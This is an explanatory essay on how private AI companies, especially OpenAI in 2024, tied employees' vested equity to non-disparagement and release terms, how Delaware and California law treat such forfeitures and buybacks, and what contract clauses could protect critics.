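# Protecting AI employees' equity from restrictions on speech: contract and legislative designs

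## How a private company can use equity to restrict speech

Employees of AI companies take much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company's ownership or profits. Employees of a publicly listed company can sell their shares on a stock exchange, but those at a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, to buyers it approves and on terms it sets. This gives the company power over its employees, including many who have left, because it can make their access to money they have already earned depend on what they say about it.

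In the best-documented case, OpenAI told departing staff until May 2024 that they would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a contract barring them indefinitely from disparaging the company. Proposals to prevent a repeat include promises in equity plans and company charters, outside control over who may sell, whistleblower statutes, and bans on making pay conditional on silence. To judge these proposals, readers need to know how the equity works and at which points a company can interfere with it.

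### Earning equity and selling it

Equity usually vests in instalments, so the employee earns part of the grant with each month or quarter of service. For example, if a grant of 4,800 units vests in equal monthly portions over four years, someone who leaves after two years has 2,400 vested units. The other 2,400 are unvested and go back to the company, and few people object, since the employee never did the work for them. But the news site Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's staff tended to assume the company could no more take back vested equity than salary it had already paid.

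The equity comes in several forms. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the employee meets stated conditions, usually time served. For years OpenAI granted profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. *OpenAI*, a May 2024 digest by the blogger thezvi, includes posts by Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story. She wrote that many people at OpenAI got more of their pay from PPUs than from base salary, and that they could sell the units only at tender offers the company hosted.

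In a tender offer, the company or investors it has chosen offer to buy holders' shares at a set price for a limited time. Fortune (2024) reported that the Japanese investment group SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share in a December 2024 tender offer. Only people who had received RSUs more than two years earlier could take part, and they had until 24 December to decide.

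A holder who misses such sales can have valuable shares but no way to turn them into cash. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had about $700,000 in shares, a large part of his net worth. He could not sell them until OpenAI had listed on the stock market and a lock-up, the period after a listing when existing holders may not sell, had ended. Ho was publicly calling the leading AI companies overvalued at the time, so illiquidity alone does not always silence people. It gives a company a means of control when the company can decide which holders may sell.

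### Promises about speech

Companies ask staff for two different promises about speech, and people often confused them in the public argument about OpenAI. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal confidential information, such as the design of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even truthfully and without revealing secrets. Piper gives the example of a former employee who tells a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper is low-quality, which could breach the clause even though it reveals nothing confidential.

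Non-disparagement agreements let former staff praise an AI company but not criticize it. Outsiders who hear only from people bound by these agreements get a biased sample and don't know it. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk whose view thezvi paraphrased, objected to non-disparagement but thought very tight security around AI work was wise. An AI company does have good reasons to guard its secrets.

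A general release is a signed waiver of legal claims against the company. Employers often ask for one at the end of a job and pay severance in return. Some add a non-disparagement clause. Anthropic had such terms in its standard severance agreements and began removing them in June 2024, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Because severance is money the employee would not otherwise get, an employee who refuses to sign is no worse off than before. OpenAI, however, asked departing employees to sign in exchange for keeping equity they thought they already owned.

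### Five things a company can do to vested equity

Between vesting and sale, a company can act on a holder's equity in five ways.

1. It can cancel the equity. The holder gets nothing. Forfeiture is the usual word where the loss follows from a condition that the holder broke or did not meet, such as signing a paper by a deadline.
2. It can buy the equity back. A redemption right lets the company do so whether or not the holder wants to sell. The holder does get cash, so the harm depends on the price, and on how much the company grows afterwards.
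3. It can refuse a transfer. A holder may have found an outside buyer, or want to give units to a charity, and still need the company's consent.
4. It can exclude the holder from a share sale, or limit how much the holder may sell. Every unit stays in the holder's account, where it buys nothing.
5. It can change the rules or demand a new signature. Equity plans commonly leave amendment and interpretation to a plan administrator, meaning the board, a committee or a delegate. A person who could sell last year may find a fresh contract in the way this year.

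Cancelling equity is the crudest of these methods and the easiest to challenge, because the holder can calculate the loss and the company has to defend the decision. Excluding a holder from a tender offer can look like a routine administrative decision. A company that promises only not to cancel equity therefore gives holders less protection than it appears to, as OpenAI's former staff found.

### OpenAI's exit papers

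The grant agreement that OpenAI staff signed on joining, which thezvi reproduced, gave a departing holder 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". Otherwise the holder's units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero". A neighbouring clause cancelled the units of anyone the company removed for cause. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given the release much thought, and even a careful reader might have expected an ordinary waiver of claims.

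The exit papers of OpenAI (2024) begin with a letter in which the company's head of personnel and its general counsel repeat the condition that departing employees must sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Employees held those units through a company called Aestas. In the same letter, Aestas's manager declares the employee a "Withdrawn Member", which starts the 60-day period. A contract of 25 numbered paragraphs, titled "General Release", follows the letter.

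The OpenAI contract contained a waiver of claims broad enough to include whistleblowing claims under federal and state law. Its other terms had little to do with settling claims. Paragraph 14, which has no end date, barred the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the contract's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone but a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. Paragraph 12 imposed a duty of confidentiality that covered even the company's staffing, practices and "philosophies". In return, paragraph 1 let the employee keep the equity units that had already vested.

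Under paragraph 11, OpenAI could recover anything it had given under the agreement, expressly including equity, if it established a breach. Employees who refused to sign could lose their units after 60 days, and those who signed could still lose them at any later date if they criticised the company or mentioned the agreement. Disputes went to private arbitration, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. The secrecy term also barred anyone who had signed from warning the next departing employee.

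OpenAI's clause is narrower than a ban on all criticism, since it covers statements calculated to harm the company's reputation. It might not cover a casual complaint to a friend, though Piper feared it would. The contract also preserved the right to file charges with government agencies and take part in their investigations, though the employee gave up any money that might result. (OpenAI whistleblowers took the company's NDAs to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in July 2024.) These exceptions help an employee who goes to a regulator but do little for one who wants to write a newspaper article. Unlike in a defamation case, truth is no defense to a claim of disparagement.

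Short deadlines put pressure on employees to sign. The grant agreement allowed 60 days, but the release became void unless the employee signed within seven, which left little time to find a lawyer and decide about what might be millions of dollars. Vox found two cases in which the papers expired after a week. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required the signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that failing to sign "could impact your equity".

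Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Piper looked for parallels and found only one other major company, TikTok, that did something similar.

### From cancelling equity to blocking its sale

One former employee declined the first set of papers and took legal advice. OpenAI then told him, in later documents that Vox reviewed, that a former employee who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other chance to sell that OpenAI might sponsor while private. The company no longer threatened to take away his units, but he might never be able to sell them.

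Besides signing, a former employee who wanted to take part in a sale had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", according to exit paperwork described in CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). A company can write a new policy at any time, and under this wording OpenAI would also judge whether a former employee had complied. Someone deciding whether to publish a critical essay could not know in advance which policy might apply or how OpenAI would interpret it.

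A small calculation shows how much such a condition can be worth to a company that never acts on it. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a former employee holds vested equity worth $2 million. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the company will let her sell if she keeps quiet, and a 50% chance if she criticises it. The expected cost of speaking is the value of the equity times the fall in the chance of selling:

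$2,000,000 × (0.90 − 0.50) = $800,000

The company has not forfeited any of her equity in this example, and it may never exclude anyone from a tender. The expected cost depends on how likely she thinks exclusion is, and vague wording is enough to change that. The calculation treats equity she cannot sell in a tender as worthless, which overstates the cost if the company is going to list on a stock market. If she expects to eventually recover half the equity's value through a listing, the cost falls to $400,000. However, an expected value understates the cost to someone with most of her wealth in a single holding, because it doesn't account for how much worse a loss is for her.

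### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the exit papers and gave up his equity. In a thread on the forum LessWrong proposing to reward him, he estimated that the equity was at least 85% of what his family's net worth would have been had he kept it. Time magazine later put its value at about $2 million.

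He refused because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wrote that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, so by refusing he avoided only the additional promises.

The refusal also broke the secrecy, because a person who has not signed a contract has no duty to hide its terms. On 17 May 2024, six days after his comments, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) gave the first full report of the lifelong non-disparagement clause. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked about it, a spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality". According to Piper's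 later account in AIWI's study, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo directly within three hours of publication.

No one has produced a case that contradicts OpenAI's claim, and it may well be true. But it is weak evidence that the clause was harmless, because OpenAI would have had no need to carry out its threat if everyone signed. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused.

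### The reversal of May 2024

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about possible cancellation of equity, and said he had not known about it and should have. He invited any former employee who had signed and was worried to contact him.

Four days later Vox published documents that made the apology harder to accept. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that managed staff equity. Those papers provided for cancelling a departing employee's equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. They also allowed OpenAI, at its sole discretion, to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and to decide which employees could join a tender offer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that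 the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman's signature does not prove that he read every clause, but the power to cancel equity was in the incorporation papers, so correcting the exit forms would not remove it.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions from staff at the company's weekly meeting on 22 May. The next day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement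 provision was mutual". In a mutual clause the company also promises not to disparage, so anyone who had negotiated one stayed bound.

This was a real concession for most former staff. AIWI cites an estimate from a LessWrong post that more than 500 people may have signed the old agreements, and only a handful have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Kokotajlo later helped organise the Right to Warn letter, in which current and former AI company staff asked for protection when they speak about risks.

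### What the memo left open

OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units did not guarantee that people could sell them. In the illustrative case above, ruling out cancellation does not reduce the $800,000, which came entirely from the chance of exclusion. Piper reported that many former employees wanted assurance that they were free of the agreement and that they could sell at the next tender offer, but the memo gave only the first assurance.

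In late May, one of them followed up by email, asking under what circumstances, if any, OpenAI would exclude current or former employees from tender events, and whether it would ever force former employees to sell their units at fair market value. He told CNBC that he had received no answer by 11 June. OpenAI said it was responding to individual inquiries. A spokesperson added that all eligible current and former employees had been offered the chance to sell at the same price in the past, whatever they had signed, and that the company did not expect this to change. The statement describes only a past practice and an expectation, and it covers only people OpenAI deemed "eligible".

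The question about forced sales arose from a clause in the Aestas documents that let OpenAI redeem a person's interest after they left, "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion", for cash equal to its fair market value. Former employees told CNBC that each time they received a grant of units, they had to send the Internal Revenue Service a document giving the grant's fair market value as $0. Staff were alarmed that the company might use this valuation to buy back their units for nothing.

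On an ordinary reading of the sentence that worried staff, OpenAI probably could not have bought back their units for $0. A claim on future profits is commonly valued at zero for tax on the day it is granted, because a liquidation that day would pay the holder nothing, but that value does not determine what the units are worth years later. OpenAI also said that it had never required a repurchase at $0. But the sentence specified no valuation method or independent valuer, so a holder could not rule out a dispute over the price with the company that was buying. The company could also choose whom to redeem and when, which could hurt a holder even at a fair price. OpenAI's valuation roughly doubled in the year to December 2024, by Fortune's account, so a holder bought out at the start of that year could have missed a gain about as large as the payment, leaving aside dilution from newly issued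 shares.

Later in June, OpenAI also told staff that it would not enforce any provision forcing redemption at fair market value and would revise its paperwork to match. It said this in a document on its equity software, which CNBC (2024) saw. The document also loosened the rules on who could sell in tender offers and how much they could sell. It did not address the "donation rounds" in which OpenAI had let current employees give vested units to charity and receive the tax benefits, and from which it could exclude former staff.

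Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from alone, since private companies generally have wide discretion over the resale and repurchase of their equity. That discretion is much more common than the threat to cancel vested units, and it remained after the scandal. OpenAI made its concessions by announcement, under pressure from the press and its own staff. The legal publication Lawfare, in a passage quoted by AIWI, observed that these concessions did not change the law that had let OpenAI propose such terms, and that another AI company could propose similar ones.

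## How courts treat forfeiture clauses and company discretion

If a company has made no special promise about speech, its employees must rely on ordinary contract and employment law. For many US technology companies, this means the law of Delaware, where they are incorporated, and the law of the state where the employee works. Delaware courts generally enforce equity documents as written. California strongly protects wages, but only some kinds of equity count as wages.

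### Conditions and promises in Delaware

A contract can discourage an employee from joining a competitor in two ways. The employee can promise not to join one, and the company can seek damages or an injunction (a court order to stop) if they break that promise. Or the contract can make payment conditional on the employee not joining a competitor. An employee who joins one then breaks no promise, but the company does not owe the money. Delaware courts ask whether a promise not to compete is reasonable in its length, its geographic reach and the interest it protects, but since 2024 they have not applied this test to conditions on payment.

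The change came in a dispute between the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald and six former partners. The firm paid departing partners part of their money over four years, and anyone who competed during that time lost whatever remained. All six joined rivals within a year and lost between $96,651 and about $5.5 million each. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2023) ruled for the partners in *Ainslie, Brad, et al. v. Cantor Fitzgerald LP*, heard in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for business disputes. She reasoned that a forfeiture can deter people from competing much as a ban does. The sums were also unrelated to any harm the firm had suffered, and the partners had no chance to negotiate the terms.

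In *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Court of Chancery and held that courts should enforce a clause that makes former partners forfeit payments if they compete, "absent unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary circumstances". The justices reasoned that a ban on competing can deprive a person of a livelihood and the public of that person's work, while a forfeiture leaves the person free to compete and lose the payment. They also relied on Delaware's partnership statute, which tells courts to give maximum effect to freedom of contract, and noted that the plaintiffs had gained from other partners' forfeitures while they were at the firm.

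Chief Justice Seitz (2024), in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, removed most of the hope this left for ordinary employees, who are not partners and may already have received their shares. Rutledge managed a plant for LKQ, a car-parts company, on a salary of $109,000. His RSU agreements provided that if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving, he would forfeit his units, the shares they had turned into and the proceeds of any shares he had sold. He did join one, and LKQ demanded eight years of proceeds, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A federal appeals court asked the Delaware justices whether the *Cantor Fitzgerald* rule applied outside partnerships. They answered that it did, even when a company demands money back rather than refusing to pay it. In January 2025 Judge Scudder (2025), in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, wrote for the federal court that LKQ could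 enforce the clauses.

The justices left open one exception, in which a court might review a clawback for reasonableness if it is so long and so ruinous that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. They did not decide whether Rutledge's case fit this exception.

Vesting therefore gives an employee little protection in Delaware. Rutledge's shares had vested, and he had received and sold them, but he could still lose the proceeds because the grant agreements provided for it. Sam Altman's assurance about vested equity in May 2024 stated a policy that a company can adopt but that Delaware law does not require.

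### Does the reasoning extend to speech?

Cantor Fitzgerald's agreement also barred former partners from disparaging the firm to the media. A partner who did so would lose the remaining payments, and the firm would redeem that partner's units for a base amount. The managing partner would decide "in good faith" and in its "sole and absolute discretion" whether a breach had occurred. But the six plaintiffs had competed with the firm, and the justices ruled only on the competition condition. They have not decided whether a company may make equity conditional on silence.

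There is a good argument that the reasoning in Rutledge's case may extend to equity forfeited for criticising a company. Someone who forfeits equity this way is as free to speak as Rutledge was to change jobs. Courts have long been suspicious of private agreements that restrain trade. If they enforce forfeitures despite that suspicion, they seem unlikely to refuse because of a less established objection to agreements that restrain speech. The First Amendment does not protect the employee here, since it limits the government and not private employers.

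However, two of the court's reasons apply poorly to speech. The justices stressed that a forfeiture does not deprive the public of the employee's services, but one that deters criticism deprives the public of that criticism. They also observed that competing often pays well. A partner who gives up $500,000 to take a job that pays $200,000 more a year is $300,000 ahead after four years. A former employee who gives up $500,000 to publish an essay usually gets none of it back.

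This difference probably affects what people do. Cantor Fitzgerald's internal documents, which the Delaware Supreme Court cites, suggest that the firm withheld payments from about 40% of former partners under its conditions. At OpenAI, Kokotajlo was apparently the first to refuse. It is plausible to say people are making a choice when 40% of them accept the loss, but a condition that almost everyone complies with works much more like a ban.

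Even so, a Delaware court would probably enforce a clear non-disparagement condition that an employee accepted at the time of the grant, unless it blocked reports that a statute protects. The court strongly prefers to enforce written terms, and legislatures rather than judges have usually made the exceptions for speech. The employee's chances improve if the company dismissed them, because the doctrine that the justices adopted assumes a voluntary departure. Bad drafting also helps the employee. OpenAI's exit contract contained a promise not to disparage and let the company recover equity once it had established a breach. That looks more like a fixed penalty for breaking a promise, which courts do examine, than a condition of payment, though a competent lawyer could easily rewrite it as a condition.

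### Promises that outlast the equity

An employee who forfeits equity may also be released from the promises made in exchange for it. The Court of Chancery ruled this way in March 2025 in a case about Alan Doorly, who had co-founded a fire-safety company and stayed on after North American Fire bought it. He received 300,000 units and promised to protect confidential information, not to compete and not to solicit staff or customers. North American Fire later fired him for allegedly planning a rival business, and the firing automatically cancelled his units, including the vested ones. The court dismissed the company's contract claims because the units were all Doorly had received for his promises, and he no longer had them.

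The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *North American Fire Ultimate Holdings, LP v. Alan Doorly* (February 2026). A promise is binding as a contract only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The justices held that courts must look for consideration at the time of signing. Doorly's units had some value then, even though he might lose them, so the later forfeiture did not remove the consideration for his promises. The case went back to the lower court, where Doorly can still challenge the promises on other grounds, such as their breadth.

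By the same reasoning, a company could cancel a critic's equity and then sue to enforce the non-disparagement clause in the same grant agreement. Accepting the financial loss would therefore not free an employee to speak. Kokotajlo avoided this problem by never signing the exit contract.

### Good faith and "sole discretion"

Equity plans often let the company decide matters in its "sole discretion". An employee who challenges such a decision as unfair would rely on the implied covenant of good faith, a term that courts read into contracts to stop one side from using its discretion arbitrarily or in bad faith. Suppose a plan bars anyone who has broken company policy from selling shares, and lets the administrator decide who has. If the administrator accuses a critic of a violation that it knows never happened, the critic has a reasonable claim under the covenant. The claim is much weaker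 if the plan lets the administrator exclude any holder for any reason.

Delaware courts are reluctant to go further. In *Nationwide Emerging Managers, LLC*, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a trial court that had implied duties inconsistent with the contract's express terms. It quoted its 2010 decision in *Nemec v. Shrader*, which describes the implied covenant of good faith as "a cautious enterprise" for dealing with developments that neither side anticipated. In *Nemec*, retired officers of the consulting firm Booz Allen complained that it had redeemed their shares at book value shortly before a sale that would have made the shares worth far more. The stock plan allowed the redemption, and the justices refused, by three votes to two, to add a term forbidding it.

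Publicity about OpenAI may have made this argument harder for new employees. Someone who joined an AI company in 2019 could say that neither side expected the company to use share sales against critics. After the reporting of 2024, a new employee who accepts the same wording will have trouble saying so, and a court could well reply that the employee should have asked for a protective clause.

A company that excludes a critic from a sale can give an administrative reason, such as a limit on the sale's size, and the critic then has to prove that the real reason was speech. Under a clause like Cantor Fitzgerald's, which makes the company's good-faith decision final, showing that the decision was wrong would not be enough.

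### California's wage rules

California is less willing than Delaware to enforce forfeitures. The justices in *Cantor Fitzgerald* listed California among the states that treat forfeiture for competition as a restraint of trade. But publishing criticism is not ordinarily a trade, so the state's wage laws help an AI researcher who wants to speak more than this rule does.

Section 206.5 of California's Labor Code forbids an employer to require a release of claims to wages due unless it has already paid those wages. A release obtained in breach of the section is void, but the two sides may still settle a genuine dispute about whether the employer owes any wages. If vested equity counts as wages due, a company that tells an employee to sign a release or lose their units is doing roughly what the section prohibits.

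Whether equity counts as wages depends on the kind of equity and what the employee had to do to earn it. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker took part of his pay as restricted stock and lost it by resigning before it vested. The California Supreme Court held that such incentive pay can be wages, but found no breach of the wage laws because he had not stayed long enough to earn it. In *Shah v. Skillz* (2024), a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages, since an option is only a right to buy shares at a set price. The dismissed employee could still claim damages for breach of contract.

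A share delivered under a vested RSU looks closer to Schachter's stock than to Shah's options, and unlike Schachter, the employee has done the work required to earn it. OpenAI's profit participation units are harder to classify because they are neither shares nor options. A company can also argue that signing a release was one of the conditions for earning the units, so no wages were due until the employee signed. But if that argument succeeded, any employer could escape section 206.5 by writing the release into its pay plan.

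Section 206.5 concerns releases of wage claims. A non-disparagement promise in the same document is a separate promise, so even if an employee wins completely under the section, a court might strike out that promise or leave it standing. The section also does not require a company to let anyone take part in a share sale.

Companies often try to avoid local employment law with a clause choosing Delaware law, and this can affect the outcome of a case. Rutledge had signed two sets of documents with LKQ that restricted him in similar ways. The federal courts applied Illinois law to his non-compete agreements and refused to enforce them, but applied Delaware law to his RSU agreements and ruled for LKQ.

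Section 925 of California's Labor Code bars employers from requiring employees who mainly live and work in the state to give up the protection of California law, as a condition of employment, for disputes that arise there. An employee can have such a clause set aside unless the employee's own lawyer helped negotiate it. The section covers contracts made or changed since the start of 2017. A clause choosing Delaware law therefore often will not bind a California employee in a dispute over wages. The company's best reply is that the equity was optional and not a condition of employment. It can also point out that courts usually apply Delaware law to the internal affairs of a Delaware company, such as the rights attached to its shares.

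### Can a company buy silence with equity it already owes?

OpenAI's exit contract offered employees only units that had already vested. If the company already owed them those units, it gave them nothing new in return, so their promise to stay silent lacks consideration.

A recent Delaware case supports this argument. Potter Anderson's *Chertok, et al. v. OnSolve, LLC* reports that in April 2026 the Court of Chancery ruled on a merger in which the buyer had refused to pay a shareholder until he signed a broad release. Sidley's *Delaware Court of Chancery Draws a Line on Release Conditions in M&A* (2026) explains that he had not consented to the merger and that the company's charter entitled him to the merger price. The buyer conceded that it could not require him to sign before paying him, and the court found a breach of the charter. Earlier Delaware decisions had held that a company cannot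 demand a release for money it owes without giving something separate in exchange.

The usual reply is that OpenAI never owed the units unconditionally, because the original grant required a departing employee to sign a general release. Brad Ainslie, one of the Cantor Fitzgerald plaintiffs, lost on this point. The partnership agreement let the firm withhold a departing partner's money until he signed a release "in a form and substance satisfactory to" the managing partner. Ainslie declined to sign, and the firm withheld $350,749. Zurn threw out the forfeitures for competition in the same opinion but upheld this one on the plain words of the agreement, and nobody appealed that part. The ruling is not a strong precedent, because Ainslie offered no legal authority for his side.

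The employee has a good answer to this, because OpenAI's grant agreement required only a general release, and the exit papers added the promises of silence and secrecy. An employee who offered to sign an ordinary release had arguably met the condition, and the company needed to give something more in exchange for the other promises. *Doorly* also supports this argument, even though the employee in that case lost. If courts look for consideration at the time a contract is signed, they should ask what more OpenAI gave when an employee signed the exit papers.

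I expect this argument to work against documents like OpenAI's, but it does little to restrain a company that has taken legal advice. Courts rarely ask whether consideration is adequate, so a modest cash payment can be enough, and Sidley suggests that deal lawyers include one. A company can also put the promise to stay silent in the original grant, before the employee has earned any equity.

The remedy is also modest. The shareholder in the OnSolve case recovered the price he was owed plus simple interest, but nothing more for the delay. A company that wrongly withholds equity for several years may pay little more than it originally owed, while the employee has had to fund a lawsuit.

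### The five company actions under these rules

Cancellation is lawful in Delaware if the grant documents clearly provide for it and the stated trigger has occurred. Otherwise, cancelling vested equity is a breach of contract, and the holder can claim the equity's value. In California, the holder may also have a wage claim. Most disputes will therefore be about what the documents say and whether the holder did what the company alleges.

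A forced buyback is harder to challenge than a forfeiture, since the holder receives money. After *Nemec*, a holder who objects only that the company chose a time that suited it will probably lose if the plan lets the company redeem at any time. The holder has a better chance of challenging the price. If the plan promises fair market value, a court can hear evidence about what the units were worth.

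When a company refuses a transfer, the holder's best argument is often the exact wording of the restriction. Matterport, a newly listed company, treated a 180-day lock-up as covering all its earlier shareholders. In January 2022, the Delaware Court of Chancery agreed with one of them, Brown, that it covered only shares held immediately after the merger that took the company public. Brown had received his shares later, and he sold them at roughly $14 each. Under Delaware's corporation statute, a new transfer restriction does not bind shares already issued unless the holder agreed to it or voted for it. Neither point helps someone whose original grant requires the company's consent to every transfer.

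Holders have the weakest claim when a company excludes them from a tender offer. A private company usually has no duty to arrange a sale, so an excluded holder has lost an opportunity to sell rather than a payment. The exclusion is also hard to call a forfeiture, because the holder still owns every unit. Unless a whistleblower statute applies or the plan promises equal access, the holder must rely on the implied covenant of good faith and prove that the company acted in bad faith.

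If a company asks a former employee to sign a new agreement and offers only what it already owes, the employee can argue that the agreement lacks consideration. But if the company has no duty to let the employee sell equity, a place in the next tender offer is something new and can be consideration for a promise of silence. OpenAI's threat to exclude a former employee from future sales was therefore easier to defend legally than its earlier threat to cancel his units.

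## Guarantees in grant agreements and equity plans

Delaware courts mostly enforce equity documents as written, so the most direct way to protect employees is to write the protection into those documents. In June 2024, a group of current and former AI company employees described what such protection should achieve.

### The Right to Warn principle

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated 4 June 2024. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risk-related concerns, "nor retaliate for risk-related criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit". The other three concern anonymous reporting, a culture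 of open criticism, and protection for people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

"Hindering" is a good choice of word because it covers more than cancellation. A company that leaves a critic's units alone but bars the critic from a tender offer has plausibly hindered a vested benefit. The company could reply that only the units had vested, and that the benefit never included a place in a future sale. It could also dispute what counts as "risk-related". A claim that the company rushed its safety tests clearly qualifies, but a claim that it misled investors may not. An employee who alleges retaliation also has to prove a motive. These problems matter little in an open letter, but employees could face them in disputes if a company copied the sentence into its equity plan.

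OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, responded that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to AIWI, she also pointed to an anonymous hotline OpenAI had opened in April 2024 and to its new Safety and Security Committee. Neither concerns equity. Google declined to comment.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI gave a fuller answer, quoted in thezvi's June 2024 post *OpenAI #8*. He thought the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, and that this could be dangerous. He wrote that a policy protecting discussion of risk without confidential material would have been "perfectly sufficient". He was objecting to the fourth principle. A company can promise not to touch a critic's vested equity without allowing anyone to reveal secrets, so it could adopt the first principle and leave the harder dispute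 over the fourth for later.

### Eight clauses

A guarantee that turned the principle into contract terms could read as follows:

1. The company will not cancel, reduce, withhold or recover vested equity, whether or not it has delivered the shares.
2. The company will not buy vested equity back against the holder's wishes, except for reasons listed in the grant and at a price that an independent valuer sets.
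3. "Cause" for dismissal means only the acts listed in the grant. It never includes criticism of the company or the raising of a concern.
4. The company will not make vested equity, or the chance to sell it, depend on any signature except on the forms attached to the grant.
5. The company will give all holders of vested equity the same chance to sell, in proportion to their holdings, and will judge all requests to transfer equity by the same written rules.
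6. The company will not change these terms for any holder without that holder's written consent.
7. Where a holder alleges that a decision was a response to speech, a judge or arbitrator will decide the matter afresh.
8. The holder may choose between a court and a neutral arbitrator, and the company will pay the holder's reasonable legal fees unless the claim is frivolous.

Small changes in wording can defeat each of these guarantees. SpaceX's *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan*, filed in 2026 with its papers for a stock-market listing, contains useful examples. Much of its language is ordinary for an equity plan, and most of it probably has nothing to do with speech, but a company could still use it to punish a critic.

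### Keeping vested equity

The ban on cancellation has to cover everything an employee can earn. If it protects only "vested shares", it may miss vested RSUs for which the company has not yet delivered the shares. SpaceX's plan lets the board defer delivery in its sole discretion, and the employee has none of a shareholder's rights until the company issues the shares. Options raise a similar problem. An employee who leaves SpaceX ordinarily has 60 days to use vested options to buy shares at the set price, and loses any options that remain. A company may have good reasons for such a deadline, but it shouldn't be able to extend it only for people who leave without speaking out.

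A promise that vested equity will never be "forfeited" can also fail if the company takes the equity back under another name. SpaceX's board may include a clawback in a grant agreement, which is a right to take back shares the holder already owns "upon the occurrence of misconduct". The clause does not define misconduct. TechCrunch saw SpaceX documents under which the company could repurchase the stock of an employee fired for cause at $0 a share. A buyback at that price has the same effect as forfeiture, so a ban on forfeiture also needs a limit on buybacks.

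The clause on buybacks needs an independent valuer because a plan like SpaceX's lets the board determine the fair market value that applies to an award. But a fair valuation doesn't protect a critic whose units are bought back shortly before the price rises. If a company redeems a critic's 2,400 units at a fair $200 each and holds a tender offer at $300 six months later, the critic misses out on $240,000. A top-up clause could require the company to pay that difference if a sale at a higher price follows within a year. Such a clause would have helped the retired Booz Allen officers in *Nemec*.

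Most start-ups would give up little by agreeing to this. Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, told TechCrunch that traditional venture-backed companies rarely have the right to buy back vested shares, except when they have fired someone for serious misconduct.

Those exceptions depend on the definition of "cause". SpaceX's definition includes fraud and serious crimes, but also "material violation or willful disregard of any Company policy", and the company decides in its sole discretion whether a dismissal was for cause. Even vested options end on the day of such a dismissal. A company with these terms could adopt a policy on public statements and cancel a critic's options by dismissing them for ignoring it.

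A clause saying that "cause does not include criticism" would stop only a company that admitted it was dismissing someone for criticism. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially for leaking information. By his account, which thezvi summarises, he had removed the confidential details from the document before sharing it. He says OpenAI told him that he was being fired rather than warned because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. This is only his account, though thezvi had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after he gave it. If it is accurate, the clause would not have protected him, because OpenAI could have cited the alleged leak. The definition of cause therefore needs a short, closed list of acts, and the company should have to prove that the act happened and that it would have dismissed a silent employee for the same act.

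A simpler option is to let employees keep their vested equity after any dismissal, with or without cause. The definition of cause then matters only for the few exceptions the company insists on keeping.

### New signatures and changed terms

OpenAI's grant agreement required a release but did not attach the form. Attaching the form lets the employee read it before accepting the job and stops the company from adding promises to stay silent later. This protection is lost if the grant refers to the attached form "or any updated version". Cantor Fitzgerald's wording required a release in a form "satisfactory to" the managing partner, which gives the employee no protection.

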